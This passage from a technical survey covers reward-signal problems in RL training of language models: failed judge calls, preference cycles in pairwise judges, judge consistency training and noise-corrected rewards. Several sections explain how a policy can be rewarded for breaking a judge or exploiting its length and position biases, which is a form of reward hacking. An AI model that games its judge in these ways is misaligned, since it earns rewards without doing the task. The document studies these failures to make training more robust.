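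Replacing missing scores with a constant c makes the update follow the gradient of E[v(y)(r(y) − c)], where v(y) is the probability that the judge returns a valid score for response y and r(y) is that score. A judge failure then raises the reward of any response that would have scored below c and lowers the reward of any that would have scored above it. NVIDIA's fallback of 0.5 is therefore a compromise. It penalizes good responses less than a zero would, but it rewards bad responses that make the judge fail. Apart from its effect on the standard deviation, masking works like filling in a value that tracks the group's average.

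If zero is not the lowest possible reward, zero-filling can reward a response for making the judge fail. *CoRPO* used rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 and −2. On that scale, a response that should score −2 would gain two points by getting a zero instead.

The number of zero rewards fell in the run by Bhattarai and colleagues, which is consistent with the derivation for zero-filling but does not confirm it. Studies of truncated responses come closer to comparing the two rules, though in those studies the policy's output is cut off, not the judge's. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which penalising truncated responses acted as reward noise, and another in which masking them helped when the limit on response length was short but not when it was long.

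### When a low average reinforces a failed response

In the four-response example, zero-filling gave C a positive advantage by lowering the group's average from 0.5 to 0.3. If 0.5 is the pass mark, the update reinforces a failed response. An update can also reinforce failed responses when every reward is valid. *CoRPO* trained Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of candidate solutions to coding and mathematics problems, with a program computing the rewards. In one early batch of a GRPO run, 18 percent of the responses failed but received a positive advantage because others in their group did worse.

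*CoRPO* replaces the group's average with a pass mark whenever the average is lower. In the example, this raises the baseline from 0.3 to 0.5, which puts C 0.1 below it, so the update correctly stops reinforcing C. But A, the best response, has a recorded reward of 0 and is now 0.5 below the baseline instead of 0.3, so the update penalizes it even more.

Using the pass mark as the baseline works better when combined with masking. B, C and D then differ from the baseline by +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, the same as if the judge had scored A. They match exactly only because the pass mark happens to equal the group's true average. Masking alone can still put a below-average response above the baseline. If C had been worth 0.45, it would have been below the average of all four responses but above the average of the remaining three.

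*CoRPO* reports mixed results for the pass mark. A model trained on coding problems with the new method solved 90.1 percent of the mathematics problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 88.8 percent for a model trained with GRPO. Its average accuracy on the coding problems was lower, at 65.5 percent compared with 67.1 percent. The comparison did not involve failed judge calls.

### How many failures a retry removes

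If each judge call fails independently with probability f, and each response gets up to k attempts, a share fᵏ of responses will have no score. The average number of calls per response is (1 − fᵏ)/(1 − f). With a failure rate of 8 percent and up to three attempts, 0.05 percent of responses remain unscored, and the judge is called an average of 1.09 times per response. In a training step with 2,048 responses, retrying would reduce the number of invalid rewards from about 164 to about one and add about 177 calls.

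This calculation is usually too optimistic, because a judge that failed once on a response is more likely to fail on it again. A response that exceeds the judge's token budget will still exceed it on a retry, and a judge run at a temperature near zero tends to repeat its output.

Suppose the judge always fails on 5 percent of responses and fails at random on 3.2 percent of calls for the rest. The overall failure rate is again about 8 percent. After three attempts, 5 percent of responses are still unscored, about a hundred times as many as the simple formula predicts. The average number of calls rises to 1.13, and most of the extra calls go to responses the judge can never score.

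A developer can tell the two cases apart by recording how often the second attempt succeeds. It would succeed 92 percent of the time if failures were independent, but only 37 percent of the time in the mixed case.

Allowing k attempts changes v(y) in the derivation to 1 − (1 − v(y))ᵏ. With three attempts, the chance of getting a score rises from 90 percent to 99.9 percent for a response the judge can usually score, but only from 10 percent to 27 percent for one it usually can't. Retries remove most of the scattered failures, which do the least damage, and leave those concentrated on particular kinds of response. For the remaining failures, the choice between zero-filling and masking matters as much as before.

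Retrying can also bias the scores. Suppose a judge gives a response 0.8 with a short comment half the time and 0.4 with a long criticism the other half, and half of the long criticisms break off before the score. The true average is 0.6. If the program retries until it gets a score, the recorded average is about 0.67, because the retries replace some of the 0.4s with 0.8s. Asking for the score in a separate short call would avoid this.

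### Failures that strike a whole group

The responses in a group share a prompt, a rubric and often a source passage, so failures may cluster by group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this kind of clustering for a related fault, wrong verdicts from programs that check mathematical answers. In 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B, errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

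The clustering depended on the form of the answer, with a correlation of 0.69 for answers with square roots, 0.47 for fractions and about zero for answers with units. Xin cautions that some of the clustering may come from differences in difficulty between prompts. If errors are common on hard prompts and rare on easy ones, they will cluster even when they are independent within each prompt. Retries fail together for the same reason. The 0.53 figure cannot be applied to judge failures, because those are missing verdicts rather than wrong ones.

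Clustering changes how many groups a given failure rate affects. If 1 percent of scores fail independently, about 27 percent of groups of 32 contain at least one failure. If failures always struck whole groups, only 1 percent of groups would be affected, but those would lose every score. Discarding every affected group therefore throws away many valid scores when failures are independent, but none when they strike whole groups.

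Dropping groups also does not remove the selection bias. Under the assumptions of the derivation, the responses in a surviving group are still the ones the judge could score, so for any one prompt the average update points in the same direction as under masking. Dropping groups does change the weight of each prompt. With 32 responses per group, a prompt with a 1 percent failure rate keeps 72 percent of its groups, and one with a 5 percent failure rate keeps only 19 percent. The policy would therefore receive much less training on prompts whose answers are hard to judge. Replacing the lost groups with other prompts restores the batch size but does not correct this imbalance.

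Masking can leave a group with too few rewards to compare:

- With two valid rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference, unless the rewards are equal.
- With one valid reward, the response equals its own average, so its advantage should be 0. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rewards and is therefore undefined here. *EgoWitness* (2026) uses this version for groups of four. The small constant that it adds to the denominator would not help if masking left a single reward.
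- With no valid reward, there is no average at all, and the program has to skip the group.

A program that masks responses should therefore count the valid rewards before it computes anything else. *iCoder-27B* defines its masked statistics only for groups with more than one valid reward.

Zero-filling always produces numbers, which can be worse than an error. If the judge scores only D in the four-response group, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.2. D, the worst response, then gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. If all four calls fail, every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't affect the update. Xin points out that the policy's weights may still change, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies.

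Smaller groups may also slow learning. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 28.4 percent with groups of four and 81.7 percent with groups of eight, but both runs had the same number of steps, so the run with groups of eight used twice as many responses. Answers in groups of four were more often all right or all wrong, which gives no signal. Masking could cause the same problem in small groups, but losing one response out of 32 is a much smaller change than halving a group of eight.

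### How random errors scale the signal

For rewards of 0 and 1, two error rates summarise how much of the judge's signal survives. The false-positive rate p is the share of bad responses that get a 1, and the false-negative rate n is the share of good responses that get a 0. On average, a good response receives 1 − n and a bad one p, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − p − n

Subtracting the group's average removes what good and bad responses have in common and leaves this gap. Gupta and Joshi explain that the scaling is exact when advantages are computed only by subtracting the average and errors depend only on whether the response is good or bad. For a language-model verifier on MATH-500, they cite rates of 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives, which would give a J of about 0.50.

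Zero-filling fits this model. If an otherwise accurate judge fails on a random share f of responses, a good response gets a 0 with probability f, and a bad response always gets a 0. So n = f, p = 0 and J = 1 − f. With a random failure rate of 8 percent, the signal keeps 92 percent of its strength. If the judge also makes errors, its J is multiplied by 1 − f, so the same failure rate would lower the MATH-500 verifier's J from 0.50 to 0.46. Masking random failures adds no wrong rewards and doesn't change J, but it leaves fewer responses in the group.

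Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses is then J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. For random zero-filling and a true pass rate s, their formula implies that the share of the original gap that remains is

√[(1 − f)(1 − s) / (1 − (1 − f)s)]

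A constant judge failure rate weakens the signal more as the policy improves. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the signal keeps 94 percent of its strength when the policy solves 10 percent of attempts, 90 percent when it solves half, 69 percent when it solves 90 percent, and only 29 percent when it solves 99 percent. At that last level, almost all the zeros in a group come from judge failures rather than bad answers.

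Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any rescaling that applies equally to the whole group. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a method against reward hacking, randomly hides some of a rubric's criteria, the same ones for every response in a group. Dividing the points by the remaining weight or by any other constant then doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor.

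The same property is useful when a judge omits a criterion for one response. If the program removes that criterion from the whole group, it compares all responses on the same criteria, and the choice of denominator no longer matters. However, this discards valid scores for the other responses. The judge could also omit the same criterion repeatedly, in which case the removals would not be random.

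Rad and colleagues conclude that the policy improves when J is above zero, drifts when J is zero, and gets worse when J is below zero. Their model assumes a large group and only two error rates, and its basic form leaves out clipping and the penalty for drift. They tested the prediction on Python programming tasks with artificial errors. A program can also correct the rewards if the error rates are known, but *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the corrected rewards become noisier as J shrinks.

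Zero-filling can make J negative only if the judge also gives false positives. Without them, good responses never score lower on average than bad ones. Suppose the MATH-500 verifier failed only on correct answers, perhaps because they are longer. If it failed on more than about 60 percent of them, wrong answers would receive more reward on average than correct ones. An overall failure rate could hide this, so developers should record the rate separately for good and bad responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the rate of invalid responses alongside the two error rates.

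### Variance that comes only from failures

Zero-filling can also mislead a developer who is choosing training prompts. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so prompts with widely varying rewards look the most useful. If valid rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, and a random share v of scores is valid, the variance after zero-filling is

v s² + v(1 − v)m²

The first term comes from differences in quality and the second only from failures. With m = 0.6, s = 0.1 and 5 percent failures, the first is 0.0095 and the second is 0.0171, so failures account for almost two thirds of the variance.

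In *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model that converts images of Japanese documents into JSON. The reward is a quality score that is set to zero if the output cannot be parsed, lacks the required top-level list, breaks off or degenerates badly. Before training, they sampled several outputs for each prompt and kept about 7,000 prompts whose rewards varied enough and whose average reward was neither too high nor too low. Their filtering program also calculates the variance among valid outputs alone, to separate variance due to parsing skill from variance due to switching between valid and invalid JSON.

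Suppose eight outputs for one document all have a quality of 0.8, but two are invalid and score 0. The standard deviation is 0.35 over all eight and 0 over the six valid ones. The larger figure still has some use for this model, because the policy wrote the invalid JSON and can learn to avoid it. When the judge produces the invalid output, the same variance is noise, and selecting prompts by it would fill the training set with prompts on which the judge fails. Chen and colleagues do not report a run without the separate calculation for valid outputs, so its effect on the trained model is unknown.

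### Which conclusions need experiments

The advantages in the examples follow from arithmetic, and the two objectives follow from the stated assumptions. How far a real policy moves towards those objectives depends on how much v(y) varies between the responses it writes. If the judge fails equally often on all of them, zero-filling mainly weakens the signal and masking mainly reduces the sample. Masking can protect judge-breaking responses only if the policy writes them fairly often. Clipping and the drift penalty may also slow or stop the shift.

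A direct test would train the same starting model with zero-filling and with masking, each with and without retries first, using several random seeds. The experimenters would make the judge fail at a known rate, on random responses in one set of runs and only on long responses in another. With random failures, the policy should keep learning under both rules, but zero-filling should fall behind masking, most clearly once the policy solves most prompts. With failures on long responses, zero-filling should shorten the policy's answers even where longer ones are better, while under masking the policy should keep giving long, poor answers. Detecting either effect would require quality ratings from people or from a judge that can score the long responses, because the training judge gives no valid scores for the responses it fails on.

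## Experiments that remove contradictory judgments during training

Even when a judge that compares responses in pairs formats every verdict correctly, the verdicts can form a preference cycle, which leaves the training program without a ranking. In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a filter for such cycles to reinforcement learning and compared it with training on unfiltered verdicts. The team, mostly from Alibaba, revised the paper in 2026 as *Voting with the Graph*. The revision renamed the method Topological Consensus Rewards, added baselines and reported how much results varied between random seeds.

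### Detecting a cycle

The judge first compares every pair of responses in the group, which takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons for G responses, or 6 for a group of four and 496 for a group of 32. The program records the verdicts in a preference graph, where each response is a point and an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A tie adds no arrow. The graph contains a cycle if following the arrows from a response can lead back to it.

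The Cycle Incidence Rate is the share of groups with at least one cycle. Liu and colleagues measured it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one response people chose and three they rejected for each prompt. The revision gives rates of 5 to 9 percent for recent judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B. A judge that chose at random between every pair would produce a cycle in 62.5 percent of groups of four, because 40 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts contain one.

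A low cycle rate doesn't always mean that a judge is coherent, because a tie cannot be part of a cycle. A judge that called every pair a tie would have a cycle rate of zero. One prompt in the first version told Qwen3-32B to answer "tie" whenever it was unsure. With that prompt, 2.3 percent of groups had a cycle and the judge's accuracy was 76.8 percent. With a prompt that asked for clear winners, 6.7 percent had a cycle and accuracy was 85.7 percent. Liu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between accuracy and consistency, but ties could explain much of it, since a tie also counts as a wrong answer when the benchmark has a preferred response.

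### Removing verdicts that break the ordering

The filter is meant to break every cycle by deleting as few verdicts as possible. Finding the smallest set to delete is computationally hard in general, although a program can search all the possibilities for a small group. The revision uses a faster greedy method. It builds an ordering by repeatedly picking the response with the highest value of wins minus losses among those left, then deletes every verdict that contradicts the ordering. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

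Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. If the method picks A first, the ordering is A, B, C, D, and the only judgment that contradicts it is that D beats A.

| Response | Net wins before | Advantage | Net wins after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1.26 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.63 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.26 |

Without the filter, A ties with B and C ties with D. Deleting one verdict separates all four.

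But A and B both start with a net score of +1, so the program could also pick B first. That contradicts the verdict for A over B, so the program deletes it. A, C and D still form a cycle, so it has to delete a second verdict. If it picks A next, it deletes D over A, and the rewards are +2 for B, +1 for A, −1 for C and −2 for D. If it picks C next, it deletes A over C, and the rewards are +2 for B, 0 for C and −1 for both A and D. The judge's verdicts are the same each time, yet A's reward ranges from +2 to −1 depending on how the program breaks ties. A search for the smallest set of verdicts to delete would always remove only D over A, because every cycle in the group includes that verdict.

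### Training results

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related method that applies its limit on changes to whole responses instead of single tokens. Qwen3-32B judged the responses to 1,000 Chinese and English training queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The main test was Arena-Hard 2.0, a set of difficult requests, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

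The pointwise baseline has the judge score each response from 1 to 10. Whenever the program finds no valid score, it records a 5. The pairwise baseline uses each response's win rate against the rest of its group. Elo, the rating system from chess, repeatedly adjusts each response's rating until the ratings settle. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences best fit all the verdicts.

| Reward for Qwen3-14B with GRPO | First version, best score | Revision, with spread between seeds |
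|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | 48.5 | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
| Pairwise win rate | 51.4 | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Elo | 51.8 | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | not tested | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Cycle filter | 52.7 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The filter scores highest in both versions. Most of its lead over the pointwise baseline comes from comparing responses in pairs, since the unfiltered win rate is already about three points ahead of pointwise scoring. In the revision, the filter adds 1.3 points to the win rate, little more than the spread between seeds, and Liu and colleagues report no significance test.

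HodgeRank provides a stricter comparison, although the revision presents it as a rival ranking method. When the judge compares every pair, the best-fitting score for each response is its net wins divided by the group size, which is constant and so cancels out of GRPO's advantages. HodgeRank therefore trains the policy on net wins without removing any verdicts, and it scores only 0.4 points less than the filter.

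The pairwise baseline should also closely match HodgeRank. In a group without ties, a response with w wins has 2w − (G − 1) net wins, so the two rewards give identical advantages. Yet their scores differ by 0.9 points. Ties may explain some of that gap, and the rest is probably chance or a difference in implementation. Because two nearly equivalent rewards differ this much, an improvement of similar size is hard to attribute to the filter.

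Another reason for doubt is that the filter changes the rewards only in groups with a cycle. If 5 to 9 percent of groups in training had a cycle, the other 91 to 95 percent would get the same rewards with or without the filter. The true rate could be higher, because answers from one policy tend to be closer in quality than the benchmark's chosen and rejected responses, and larger groups have more chances to contain a cycle.

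If removing cycles causes the improvement, the filter should help most when the judge produces many cycles. The first version tested four judge prompts, which allows a rough check of this.

| Judge prompt | Groups with a cycle | Win rate | Cycle filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.6 | 0.6 |
| P3 | 5.7% | 50.0 | 51.1 | 1.1 |
| P4 | 2.3% | 51.4 | 52.0 | 0.6 |
| P5 | 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.7 | 1.5 |

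The gain was the same for the prompts with the highest and lowest cycle rates. Four prompts are too few to rule out a relationship between cycle rate and gain, but these results give little support for one.

An ablation in the first version compares different ways of breaking cycles. The unfiltered win rate scored 51.2. Deleting a random verdict from each cycle until no cycles remained scored 51.6, reversing a random verdict instead scored 51.0, and the full filter scored 52.7. The results suggest that any benefit depends on deleting the right verdicts, because all three methods remove every cycle and all three should have helped if contradictions were harmful in themselves. The differences are again small, however.

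Some of the reported figures also conflict. In the first version, two tables list different judge prompts but identical filter scores for coding, mathematics, writing and the overall result. In the revision, the filter's score with prompt P2 is 52.9 in the main results and 51.8 in the comparison of prompts. The 1.1-point difference is almost as large as the filter's lead over the win rate.

The GSPO results in the first version are mixed. On Arena-Hard, the filter scored 52.3 and the win rate 51.8. On WritingBench, a writing test scored on a different scale, the win rate scored 8.373 and the filter 8.322.

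### What the experiments measured about stability

The abstract of the first version claims a significant improvement in training stability, but the main results are the highest scores reached at any step in two runs. A run that peaked at 52.7 and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed there. Using the highest score also favours noisier methods, because they have more chances of an unusually good result.

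The first version also uses the word to describe how little scores vary between judge models. Across three judges, Arena-Hard scores varied by 0.7 points with the filter and 2.47 with the win rate. The largest gain, 2.27 points, came with Qwen3-14B as the judge. This suggests the filter may make the choice of judge less important, which would be useful to a developer who can't afford a strong one. The comparison doesn't show whether a single training run is less likely to diverge.

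The revision's results across random seeds are a more direct measure of stability. They varied by ±1.1 with the filter and ±1.0 with the win rate, so filtering did not make the outcome more repeatable.

### Are contradictions noise?

The case for the filter depends on the responses having a true order and on cycles coming mainly from random mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested this idea in simulations with groups of 8 to 12 responses and judges that were right on 70 to 90 percent of pairs. On average, 85.2 percent of the verdicts the greedy method deleted were errors, compared with about 20 percent if verdicts were deleted at random. The greedy method's accuracy rose with group size, from 76.3 percent for groups of eight to 91.6 percent for groups of twelve.

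The filter has far fewer contradictions to detect in small groups. Suppose a judge compares every pair among four responses whose true order is A, B, C, D, and gets one pair wrong. If the two responses are neighbours in that order, as when the judge prefers C to B, its judgments still form a consistent but wrong ranking, and the filter finds nothing. This is true for three of the six pairs.

Two of the other three mistakes create a cycle among three responses. Each response has one win and one loss within the cycle, so the graph offers no way to identify the wrong verdict, and the filter has a one in three chance of deleting it. For the last mistake, D over A, the outcome depends on which response the method picks first, as in the worked example. With ties broken at random and all six mistakes equally likely, about 38 percent of the deleted verdicts would be errors. An exhaustive search for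 the smallest set would raise this to 56 percent. Both are better than the 17 percent expected from random deletion, but well below the simulated results for larger groups. Liu and colleagues varied the group size in training from four to seven.

The measured cycle rates also suggest that most of a judge's errors are not independent noise. With prompt P2, Qwen3-32B disagreed with the human choice on about 14 percent of pairs. If each verdict in a group of four had an independent 14 percent chance of being wrong, about a third of groups would contain a cycle. The measured rate was 6.7 percent, which independent errors would produce if only 2.3 percent of verdicts were wrong.

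Several things could explain the difference. Ties lower the cycle rate, and mistakes between responses of similar quality often leave a consistent ranking. A judge may also have stable preferences that people don't share, so it would repeatedly disagree with them without contradicting itself. A cycle filter would not remove those errors.

A cycle can also arise when the judge makes no mistake. Prompt P2 lists five criteria with weights that add up to 100. Three responses might rank as follows:

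| Criteria | Combined weight | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 30 | A, B, C |
| Format; handling of ambiguity | 35 | B, C, A |
| Clarity; engagement | 35 | C, A, B |

If the judge picks the response that wins on the criteria with more total weight, its verdicts can form a cycle even when each one follows the rule. For example, A can beat B by 65 to 35, B can beat C by 65 to 35, and C can beat A by 70 to 30. A judge that scored each response on every criterion and compared the weighted totals could not produce a cycle.

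In this group, each response has one win and one loss, so the unfiltered rewards are all 0 and the policy learns nothing. That is reasonable for three responses that are good in different ways. The filter deletes one verdict, which changes the rewards to +1, 0 and −1 and the advantages to +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The program's tie-breaking rule then entirely determines which response the policy learns to repeat and which it learns to avoid.

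Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can remove valid preferences when cycles reflect real trade-offs. They suggest weighting verdicts by the judge's confidence, consulting several judges, or checking whether the same pattern of cycles recurs across prompts. A developer could also keep the net wins and record the cycle rate only as a diagnostic, since HodgeRank did almost as well without deleting anything.

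### Conflicts between objectives

Some systems collect a separate preference for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then discard response pairs on which these preferences conflict. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding all such pairs, reporting that this can remove useful training information and worsen alignment.

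Two labels that conflict can both be right if they concern different objectives, as when one answer to a medical question is more helpful and another is safer. But if a judge compares three answers in pairs on safety alone and its verdicts form a cycle, at least one verdict is probably wrong, because no single scale of safety fits all three.

Vu and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without computing a separate reward for each. They estimate how strongly a label would change the policy by measuring the gap between the policy's current preference and the preference expected under one objective. For example, a policy might give each of two responses a 0.5 probability of being better. If helpfulness favours the first response with probability 0.9, the helpfulness label is expected to push the policy towards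 it with a strength of 0.4. If harmlessness favours the first response with probability 0.2, the harmlessness label is expected to push the policy away from it with a strength of 0.3.

Averaging the two would leave a push of only 0.05 and hide that both objectives disagree strongly with the policy. Discarding the pair would lose both labels. Vu and colleagues instead treat each combination of a response pair and an objective as a separate question, and collect the labels they expect to be most informative. They then combine the objectives' gradients during training with a method designed to handle conflicts.

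The experiment ran for six rounds with 300 labels each, and the policy wrote new responses in every round. On a dataset that covers helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen3.5-9B reached an average reward of 10.72, compared with 9.37 when the program chose labels at random. This comparison tests the whole selection method, so it doesn't show how much the conflicting pairs contributed to the gain. It also doesn't test cycles or GRPO. But it gives developers a reason to separate verdicts by objective before checking them for contradictions, because a filter could otherwise treat a real trade-off as an error.

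### Training a judge to contradict itself less

A developer can train the judge to produce fewer contradictory verdicts instead of deleting them. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3-8B, as both policy and judge. The model writes four responses to each prompt and judges each pair four times, swapping the order of the two responses in half of the comparisons. The policy's reward is based on each response's win rate. The judge's reward for a verdict is +1 if the winner also has the higher overall reward in the group, −1 if it has the lower one, and 0 if the two are equal.

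In the four-response example above, with one verdict per pair and ignoring an adjustment for length, this rule gives the verdict D over A a reward of −1. A over B and C over D get 0 because the two responses in each pair have equal win rates, and the other three verdicts get +1. The contradictory verdict still counts towards the policy's reward in this step, but the judge becomes less likely to repeat it.

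On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general questions, training raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 52.37 to 59.90 percent. Without the judge's reward, the win rate reached 54.50 percent. Consistency training therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, although Ou and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between seeds.

*Judge as A Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConsJudge, a method that selects consistent judgments before training. The judge evaluates answers from systems that retrieve documents, and picks the best and worst answer under each of eight prompts that stress different qualities. A second model measures how similar each written judgment is to the others. DPO then trains the judge to prefer the judgment most similar to the others over the least similar one.

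As a test of the selection method, picking the two judgments at random instead lowered the accuracy of the judge's top-ranked answers from 52.34 to 50.47 percent with Llama3-8B as the judge, and from 53.61 to 53.29 percent with Qwen2.5-14B. Hiding the reference answer from the Llama3-8B judge reduced accuracy much further, to 41.07 percent. Agreement among judgments helped, but far less than access to the reference answer. The policies learned from DPO pairs, so the results don't show how the judge would behave in a GRPO run.

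In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) address contradictions between scoring formats, such as when a judge gives A a higher score than B but prefers B when it sees them together. They train a judge in three stages, the last of which uses GRPO to reward agreement between individual scores and pairwise verdicts. Leaving out that stage lowered agreement with human annotations on the PandaLM test set from 76.83 to 74.50 percent. The judge also received less training without it, so the consistency reward may not account for the whole difference. Yang and colleagues trained only the judge and did not test whether a policy would learn more from it.

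### Biases that produce no cycle

A judge can be consistent and still be useless. Suppose a judge compares four responses in pairs and always picks the second response shown, and the program always shows the lower-numbered response first. Response 4 then beats the other three, response 3 beats 1 and 2, and response 2 beats 1. The preference graph has no cycle, so a filter that removes contradictory judgments deletes nothing, and the policy's reward depends only on how the program numbered the responses.

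SERL's consistency reward would not expose this position bias either. Every verdict agrees with the overall ranking and gets +1, and equal rewards give GRPO no signal for changing the judge. Swapping the order in half of the comparisons solves this problem, because each response then wins half the time, so their win rates are equal and the verdicts get 0 instead of +1.

Ou and colleagues saw this kind of bias when they removed the swaps but kept the consistency reward. The judge began to favour the second response, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 54.01 percent instead of 59.90. Removing only the consistency reward lowered the win rate slightly less.

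A judge that prefers long answers can also rank responses consistently, so swapping their order doesn't reveal the preference. SERL therefore counts a comparison only if the two responses differ in length by less than about 20 percent, and gives a shorter winner more credit. When Ou and colleagues removed this rule, the average summary grew to more than 1,000 tokens within a few training steps, while with the rule it stayed around 600.

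## Experiments that correct or re-check rewards instead of discarding them

Discarding a doubtful reward also discards whatever the judge got right about the response. A training program can instead keep the reward and adjust it statistically, or use more computation to get a better one.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat wrong rewards as random noise. Rewards are 0 or 1, with a false-positive rate p and a false-negative rate n. If R is the reward that a response deserves, its average recorded reward is

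p + (1 − p − n)R

The backward correction solves this expression for R. It replaces each recorded reward r with

(r − p) / (1 − p − n)

The denominator, J, is the share of the signal that remains after the errors. With p = 0.1 and n = 0.2, J is 0.7, so a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. A good response gets a 1 eight times in ten, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A bad response gets a 1 once in ten, so its corrected reward averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The developer has to know both error rates. The correction also magnifies noise when J is small. At J = 0.2, the corrected rewards for a recorded 0 and a recorded 1 differ by 5.

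The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, n. It multiplies each response's gradient by n if the recorded reward is 1 and by n − 1 if it is 0. With n = 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, the average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a good response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a bad one. The update therefore makes bad responses less likely, which makes good ones more likely because the probabilities add up to 1. A different false-positive rate would change the size of the step but not its direction.

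Neither correction would have any effect in ordinary GRPO. Each one shifts and rescales every reward in a group in the same way, and GRPO cancels such changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation to compute advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore omit the division, and with the forward correction they also omit the subtraction.

This change makes their results harder to interpret. Under their noise model, uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the right direction on average, but only J times as strongly as noise-free rewards would. The corrected runs also handle groups in which every answer gets 0 differently. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal, while the forward correction makes all of its answers less likely. None of the runs combined uncorrected rewards with the new treatment of groups, so that treatment could account for some of the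 improvement.

### Re-examining rejected answers

A program that compares mathematical answers with a key can reject a correct answer because of its form, such as 12/36 where the key has 1/3. To estimate how often this happens, Cai and colleagues have TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, re-check a random tenth of the rejected answers at each training step.

Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. If the program sends 60 of the rejected answers to TinyV and TinyV overturns 12 of the rejections, there are probably about 120 wrong rejections in all. The estimated false-negative rate is 120/(400 + 120), or 23 percent. The estimate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right.

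The table gives each policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
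| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four policies. They could not have helped much, because the program sent only a tenth of the rejections to TinyV. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it sent 8.1 percent of all responses and TinyV overturned 22.9 percent of those rejections, so appeals changed fewer than 2 percent of the rewards. Some of the reversals were probably mistakes, which may explain the lower accuracy.

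The forward correction raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. It needed only 8,255 TinyV calls in the whole Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run. On a more lenient measure, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is correct, two policies scored higher with the correction than with the checker alone, and the other two scored slightly lower.

A single error rate doesn't describe errors that depend on the response. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad answers. It also rejects 5 percent of correct answers in a standard format and 45 percent of those in an unusual one. If both formats are equally common among correct answers, the average false-negative rate is 25 percent and J is 0.55. After the backward correction, the reward for a correct answer averages 1.36 in the standard format and 0.64 in the unusual one, though both should average 1. The policy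 still learns to prefer the format the checker handles better.

Cai and colleagues injected errors at these rates and found that both corrections still helped. Average accuracy was 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward one. Without a correction, accuracy fell from 20.3 to 17.6 percent. That decline is surprising because J was positive for both formats, so the policy should have improved slowly. It is another reason to suspect that the treatment of groups contributed to the difference.

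### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use an LLM judge only where a reward model, which takes less compute to run, is likely to be wrong. Reward models learn from human preferences and output a number without writing a judgment. Theirs reads a prompt with two responses and estimates the difference in reward. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs of responses.

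They measure uncertainty with a method known as SNGP, short for spectral-normalized Gaussian process. It converts the reward model's internal representation of a pair into a list of 4,096 numbers, φ, and computes

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

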